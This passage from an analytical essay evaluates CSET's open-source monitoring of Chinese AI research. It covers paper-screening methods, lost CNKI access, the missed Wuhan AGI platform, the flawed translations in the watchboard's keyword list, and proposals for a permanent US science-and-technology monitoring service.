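This is a clear improvement on 2023, since readers can see how many papers the experts rejected at each stage. The reported rejection rates were 93 percent for papers from the keyword search and 22 percent for those from the first co-author search. These rates aren't directly comparable, because papers from the keyword search needed approval from both experts, while those from the co-author search needed it from only one. If both searches had required two approvals, the second rate would have been at least 45 percent.

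Searching through co-authors is still far more efficient, but it could easily miss a group that works alone, because it leads from known scientists to the people they work with. The team again started with 48 names from its earlier research.

The authors don't report how often the two experts disagreed in the first round. A percentage alone wouldn't show how consistent their judgments were, because two people who each rejected 90 percent of papers at random would agree 82 percent of the time. The experts disagreed about 109 papers from the first co-author search. The authors kept these papers but didn't use them to find others. Some disagreement is normal in this kind of work. According to the documentation for the *Merged Academic Corpus*, the database of CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), two sets of researchers labelled 256 articles as relevant or irrelevant to AI safety and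 agreed on 75 percent of them.

Two other checks support the BCI study. The team ran a separate keyword search for patents, and the experts judged 114 of 346 to be relevant. Every institution that held one of these patents also appears in the papers. In addition, 13 of the 15 working scientists who won China's Huanao Award for BCI research in 2023 have papers in the collection. This is better evidence than a match with the team's own earlier list, because other people chose the winners. It shows that the search finds leading BCI researchers, but not that they want to enhance healthy people, since a better electrode could be used for treatment or enhancement.

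The experts also noticed things that counting papers would not reveal. Riesenhuber was surprised by how many papers dealt with detecting emotions, and he called controlling drones with brain signals a gimmick for now, since hand controls work much better. The study's conclusion that Chinese BCI research is comparable in sophistication to American and British work is less secure, because it depends on what the two experts already knew about research elsewhere. Nobody collected American or British papers and rated them in the same way.

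### Missing papers

CSET's 2023 study acknowledges several gaps. Countries don't usually publish strategic research. Georgetown's library had no subscription to the full text of Chinese theses, whose titles suggest they may be relevant more often than journal articles. The study offers its spreadsheet and the 850 papers for inspection, but concedes that outsiders can't reproduce the experts' decisions about what to include. Releasing a sample of the rejected papers could reduce this problem by letting another expert judge both groups without knowing which was which.

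Foreign access to Chinese papers has also become less reliable. According to the South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily*, China's internet regulator had been investigating CNKI because it held sensitive information about major projects and core technologies. From 1 April 2023, CNKI suspended foreign downloads of theses, conference papers, patents and statistics. Librarians from several countries protested in the Council on East Asian Libraries' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023) and asked CNKI to stop deleting the index records of withdrawn material, so that researchers could at least see that the material existed.

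Much of this material later became available again. According to East View's *Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored* (2024), theses in only a few fields, such as literature, education and economics, were available in March 2024. A month later East View had restored the other theses, but patents and the citation database remained suspended. *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024), a notice from the University of California's digital library (CDL), adds that CNKI had removed some journal articles during a copyright review and that users could no longer find them by searching. To outside observers, a copyright dispute can therefore look as if a line of research has disappeared, which is one of the authors' warning signs.

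Gaps like these can distort publication counts. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) traces apparent fluctuations in China's output in OpenAlex, a large open database, to changes in the database's coverage of CNKI. Of the 5,140 works from 2000 to 2023 that OpenAlex labels as Chinese-language, only 46 came from CNKI. CSET's own merged database included CNKI at the time of the 2023 study, but ETO no longer lists it as a source. Anyone who repeated the study without searching CNKI directly would probably find fewer Chinese-language papers, even if Chinese scientists were writing just as many.

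Even complete data wouldn't show who is ahead. ETO warns in its documentation against using the *Research Almanac*, which counts only English-language publications, for that purpose. It also notes that companies and armed forces may never write up some of their research.

### The missing companies

None of the 12 leading institutions in the 2023 study is a company, although companies develop China's leading models. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and that within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard. That month, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models.

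Two of these companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, started in 2023, after the period the study covers, so it can't be faulted for missing them. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University, according to MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, so the papers did point to the right university. But an analyst could not have told from 139 Tsinghua papers which group was about to build an important company.

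The results for Alibaba and ByteDance are harder to excuse, because both were already large companies. Alibaba was on the 2022 list and has some papers in the collection, but too few to reach the top 12. ByteDance was neither among the 20 institutions nor in the top 12. Part of the reason is that the authors chose not to focus on generative AI, which includes large language models.

In *Wuhan's AI Development*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) acknowledge that DeepSeek's success has made observers reassess China's position, but stress that the leading state-funded institutes are also exploring other routes to AGI. Scientific papers are a reasonable way to follow those institutes, but analysts would learn more about companies that train large models from their computing power and hiring, and from tests of their models.

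## Wuhan and the case for a permanent US monitoring service

In May 2021 the inland city of Wuhan opened an AI computing centre. The same month, CASIA, the electronics company Huawei and the city's East Lake high-tech zone announced plans for a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform". Chang and her colleagues were looking for this kind of project but missed it. In their July 2022 report, Hannas and colleagues describe this failure alongside their success at Xiamen and blame it on the lack of "a robust monitoring protocol". They also list earlier signs and ask whether they could have forecast what happened.

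### The signs before May 2021

In mid-2021 the authors ranked Chinese organisations by their AI papers in CNKI. Wuhan University's School of Information Management came second for 2020, which surprised them, and two other Wuhan universities were in the top 20. But the school had been first in 2015, so anyone following the rankings would have seen it slip. Here are the three Wuhan entries beside the three fastest-growing organisations in the top 20:

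| Organisation | Papers in 2015 (rank) | Papers in 2020 (rank) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renmin University, Beijing | 221 (80) | 770 (7) | 248% |
| Beijing Normal University | 311 (46) | 718 (11) | 131% |
| Peking University, School of Electronics Engineering and Computer Science | 386 (31) | 795 (6) | 106% |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 345 (42) | 632 (17) | 83% |
| Huazhong University of Science and Technology, Wuhan | 459 (25) | 595 (20) | 30% |
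| Wuhan University, School of Information Management | 1,037 (1) | 1,249 (2) | 20% |

An alert for rapid growth would have sent analysts to Beijing first, and one for high volume would have gone off in 2015, six years before the platform. The counts also look unreliable, since one school at Wuhan University has far more papers than all of Zhejiang University, which has 770. The school's count may include papers from across the university.

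Another sign was the annual AGI conferences that Liu Kai, a professor at Huazhong Normal University in Wuhan, has sponsored since 2016. A disproportionate number of attendees come from the city. The authors were already collecting the names of speakers at AGI conferences, so they could have noticed this and learned that some academics in Wuhan were interested in AGI. However, their list of institutions places Liu at Bohai University in the north-east.

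The strangest sign was a $10.2 million grant from the National Natural Science Foundation to a project at Huazhong University of Science and Technology. The authors had compiled 118 other grants that the foundation made for AI and brain research in 2018 and 2019, and this one was 88 times their average of about $116,000. Another project received $2.8 million, and the two grants together nearly equaled the other 118 combined. The authors treated both as outliers and left them out of the totals.

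Any system that flags unusual grants would have caught both. But the larger one paid for a system to map whole brains, and the university's brain-mapping institute is in Suzhou, near Shanghai. An analyst who traced that grant would have found neuroscientists, and it's hard to see how they would have led the analyst to a computing centre built on Huawei's technology.

The announcement in May 2021 was a much better clue than any of these. The platform's name contains 通用人工智能 ("general AI"), which is on the authors' keyword list, so a daily news search would probably have caught it at once. Two more chances came that year. In July CASIA announced Zidong Taichu, a model for images, text and sound that used the Wuhan centre's computers, and in December its scientist Wang Jinqiao described the city as a key node in AI development. The authors mention China's long practice of moving sensitive research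 inland, but the people behind this project were publicizing it in press releases. A standing system would have given useful, prompt notice of the project, but not a forecast.

### What the 2025 report added

Hannas and his colleagues continued to monitor Wuhan. CSET's 2023 study has a note on an AI institute that Peking University and the city had founded a few months earlier, and in May 2025 they published a full report on the city. It describes two groups with roots in Beijing. Wuhan AI Research, led by CASIA, started in December 2021, planned to employ 200 researchers and works on large models. The Peking University institute, whose chief scientist is BIGAI director Zhu Songchun, has built a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society with millions of simulated people in which officials could try out policies.

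Chang and her coauthors think the simulator will help manage Wuhan's residents while learning from them, until it develops into AGI and Beijing extends it nationwide. The evidence for the simulator and its purpose is good. Zhu presented version 1.0 at a forum in October 2024 and said its uses included monitoring population flow. The claim that it will lead to AGI rests mostly on its developers' hopes.

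Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than the authors suggest. They write that a grant guide from the National Natural Science Foundation "confirmed" state backing for the simulator, but the passage they quote is about realistic simulation of physical processes and mentions neither Wuhan nor society. They also treat a Tsinghua University simulator as further work on the same project. But the simulated people in the Tsinghua system run on large language models, according to the title of the Tsinghua paper, and the Wuhan simulator is supposed to be fundamentally different from that technology.

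The AI centre's computing capacity grew from 100 petaflops in 2021 to 400 in 2024 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). Nvidia's H100 chip delivers about one petaflop at the precision common in AI training. If the centre's capacity is measured at the same precision, it equals about 400 H100s, which is useful to local companies but very little for training a leading model. Wuhan as a whole expected to reach 30,000 petaflops in 2025.

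Chang and her coauthors write that the project had drawn no attention outside China. Yet one of their sources is an English-language article that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, published two days after the forum and seven months before their report. Even an English news alert would have been enough to catch this event.

### How the watchboard was meant to work

The pilot that Hannas and colleagues described in 2022 was meant to prevent another Wuhan. It starts with the database of people and organisations. Analysts use the lists of warning signs to choose keywords in both languages, then periodically search for them in the database, CSET's collection of scholarly papers, and the internet, including feeds from Google News and LexisNexis. Software removes duplicates, plots how often a topic appears in the news and sends alerts to analysts, who decide what deserves a closer look.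 Hannas and colleagues also proposed surveying AI experts occasionally to decide which terms should count most.

They distinguish a watchboard from ordinary monitoring, which they call "observation without expectation". A watchboard measures progress towards a defined end. Nobody agrees on what general AI would look like, so theirs is somewhere between the two.

Wuhan is a good test of the keywords. The list would have matched the platform's name, but it has no entry for "large model" (大模型) or "multimodal" (多模态), the obvious terms for Zidong Taichu. It translates "embodiment", the idea behind the social simulator, as 体现, an everyday verb meaning "to reflect" or "to show". Chinese writers on embodied AI use 具身, as the authors do in 2025. A search for 体现 would return many unrelated articles and miss many of the relevant ones.

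Other entries also mean something different in Chinese, like the "architecture search" that refers to buildings and the stock traders' index. "Intelligence explosion", the idea that AI could rapidly improve itself, appears as 知识爆炸, "knowledge explosion", a common phrase for the growing amount of information in the world. "Long-term knowledge" appears as 长知识, which people say when they have learned something new. These look like word-for-word translations that nobody checked against Chinese papers. The team did test its translations for the 2023 study.

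Even good keywords create a lot of reading. In the study of brain-computer interfaces, the experts kept only about one in 15 papers from the keyword search. At the same rate, a permanent watchboard would need people to read about 15 alerts for every useful one.

The pilot doesn't seem to have become the permanent service Chang and co-authors wanted, though parts of it may have continued inside CSET. In 2022 they wrote that it would be fully operational once it had a stable owner, funding, expert benchmarks and mature software. A year later, in CSET's study of scientific papers, they called their labour-intensive approach unsustainable without automation and institutional sponsors. The 2025 report describes no watchboard in operation and repeats their "standing plea" for serious resources.

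### The argument for a US service

The case for a permanent US monitoring service starts from the claim that public sources reveal a great deal, and the Wuhan example supports it. Victor (2024), who has worked as a senior China analyst at the Department of Defense, sensibly limits this claim in *China's Thickening Information Fog*. Victor writes that open sources rarely give insight into secrets such as war plans, but usually provide the basic evidence about leaders' intentions, the economy and social trends. General AI involves both kinds of information, since Zhu Songchun's aims are public and a company's unreleased model is secret.

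They also claim that US agencies neglect these sources. In *Establishing a new open-source National Science and Technology Analysis Center*, Chhabra, Hannas and colleagues write that the agencies have marginalised open-source work since the Cold War and treat it as an aid to secret intelligence. Hannas worked in this field at the CIA, so he knows the problem well but isn't a neutral judge of it. Victor independently reaches a similar view, calling the Chinese material still available "almost certainly underexploited".

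The agencies have recently done more. According to Newsweek, the head of the CIA's Open Source Enterprise told Bloomberg that the agency was developing an AI tool for open-source work. A person with knowledge of the matter said it would cover science and technology. The tool may help officials, but it does little for universities and companies. In *China, Open-Source Information, and Transparency*, Cheng (2020) complained that people could read the products of the government's Open Source Center only on government-approved computers.

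The authors argue that China does the opposite. According to CSET's summary of *China's STI Operations*, the January 2021 report by Hannas and Chang, the Chinese system dates to 1958 statutes and has some 100,000 workers. Chhabra and colleagues put the number at "more than 60,000". The larger figure includes field operatives as well as the open-source collectors and analysts counted in the smaller one. In *The National Interest*, CSET reports, the larger figure became 100,000 analysts scouring the globe.

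The Chinese word 情报 (qíngbào) can mean either "intelligence" or "information", which makes any count harder to interpret. Some of these people may do work that Americans would expect of a science librarian or a database company. In 2022 Chang and her colleagues estimated that the Chinese effort was two or three orders of magnitude larger than the American one, which would imply between 100 and 1,000 people in the United States. A fair comparison would have to include American librarians, patent researchers and corporate analysts who do similar jobs.

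Other sources support the system's importance, but not its size. *Sources and Techniques*, a 1991 Chinese manual, credits the scientist Qian Xuesen with first proposing in 1983 that collecting information is a science. Haver's *Private Eyes* (2023) describes companies, state research organisations and universities that help China's military exploit foreign open sources. In a Bloomberg interview that CSET quotes, Hannas himself called the collection of open material "arguably the most benign aspect" of China's search for foreign technology.

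The last part of the argument is that better information would prevent both surprises and false alarms. The authors' example of a false alarm is the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. They fear that Americans who take Chinese proclamations at face value could support a similar crash programme in AI. CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) makes the related argument that less access to data raises the risk of miscalculation.

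The missile gap is an awkward example, however, because spy satellites did the most to disprove it, and they were among America's most closely guarded secrets. It supports the case for better intelligence in general more than for open sources in particular. Better information also doesn't always calm people. After the Wuhan report, Hannas told Newsweek, in remarks that CSET reproduces, that "we need to work quickly and smartly" and that billions more for data centres would not be enough. To prevent false alarms, a monitoring service would have to publish its disappointing results as prominently as its discoveries.

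### A small team or a new agency

Chhabra and colleagues propose a National Science and Technology Analysis Center, an independent body like the National Science Foundation. It would advise on research funding, hiring and international partnerships, and detect unwanted technology transfer. They want it outside the intelligence community, partly because the law restricts what intelligence agencies can share. Hannas and Chang recommended the same centre in January 2021. A bill in Congress that year proposed an Open Translation and Analysis Center, which would address part of the problem by making foreign-language material available in English.

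By 2022 Hannas and colleagues had scaled down their request. They wrote that officials agreed with them in principle, but discussions always stalled over where to put the service. No intelligence agency was suited to own it, nobody wanted to fund a new organisation, and joint task forces last only months. Hannas and colleagues now asked for eleven people: six Chinese linguists, a database manager, a software engineer, an editor, a project manager and someone to handle outside contacts. The team would start with Chinese AI or another priority field and could expand later.

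The small team is the better first step because it would test the idea cheaply. At an assumed $200,000 a person, it would cost $2.2 million a year before data subscriptions. After a year or two, the sponsor could count how many alerts had been useful and how many had arrived before the news reached Washington by other routes. A new agency would require a much larger commitment before anyone had this evidence.

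In May 2025 Hannas and colleagues still saw no dependable American or allied system for following Chinese AI. Two of them had recently attended government-sponsored events on AGI in the United States and Britain, and they reported that the participants discussed only large language models.

### Objections

A new monitoring service would have different readers than the CIA and the Defense Department do, which is the best reply to the concern that it might duplicate their work on China. The US government has long refused to share foreign intelligence with companies, partly because it has no fair way to choose who benefits. A service that published everything would avoid that problem.

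Better machine translation is a stronger objection to the 2022 staffing plan, in which more than half of the posts are for linguists. In 2024 Victor thought AI could scan official speeches quickly and spot changes in wording, but could not yet replace an analyst's knowledge of the context. Language models have improved a lot since then and can read a whole article and judge whether it is relevant, which would remove many of the problems with keywords. A team would probably need fewer translators today, but it would still need people who can tell when an institute is exaggerating.

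Monitoring could also harm scientific exchange. A researcher quoted in The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) considered the shrinking space for research in both countries a bigger problem than lost databases. Chang and co-authors say they want more contact with Chinese scientists, and in 2023 they proposed recording these scientists' foreign ties as a basis for outreach on AI safety. But in 2022 they had proposed passing evidence of harmful technology transfers to the authorities. A scientist who knew that one database might serve both purposes would have good reason to stay away. The service would need to keep the two tasks apart, and the proposals don't explain how.

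The hardest objection is that sources may close once people use them. Bloomberg, summarising a 2023 report in *The Wall Street Journal*, wrote that Beijing had restricted foreign access to data partly because studies from American think tanks, including CSET, had alarmed officials. CSET called the loss of access "dismaying" and said it would carry on. Writing in Time, its researchers defended their work as accurate and responsible, but this doesn't answer the objection, because accurate research can also alarm officials.

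CSET is unlikely to be the main cause, because the restrictions began earlier and go well beyond science. Victor cites a MERICS finding that Chinese ministries published 88 percent of their top-level policy documents in 2015 and 68 percent in 2022. He attributes the trend mainly to Xi's concern with security, tension with Washington and the concentration of power. Still, he suggests the US government consider protecting fragile public sources much as it protects secret ones.

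That advice conflicts with the plan to share results widely. The service may lose sources it names, but without naming them it can't easily show outsiders that its findings are right. It could compromise by publishing the findings quickly and withholding the details of a few vulnerable sources. It could also save copies of public documents as they appear, as Victor recommends. This is the best reason to make the service permanent, because a team that starts after a database has closed can't copy it.
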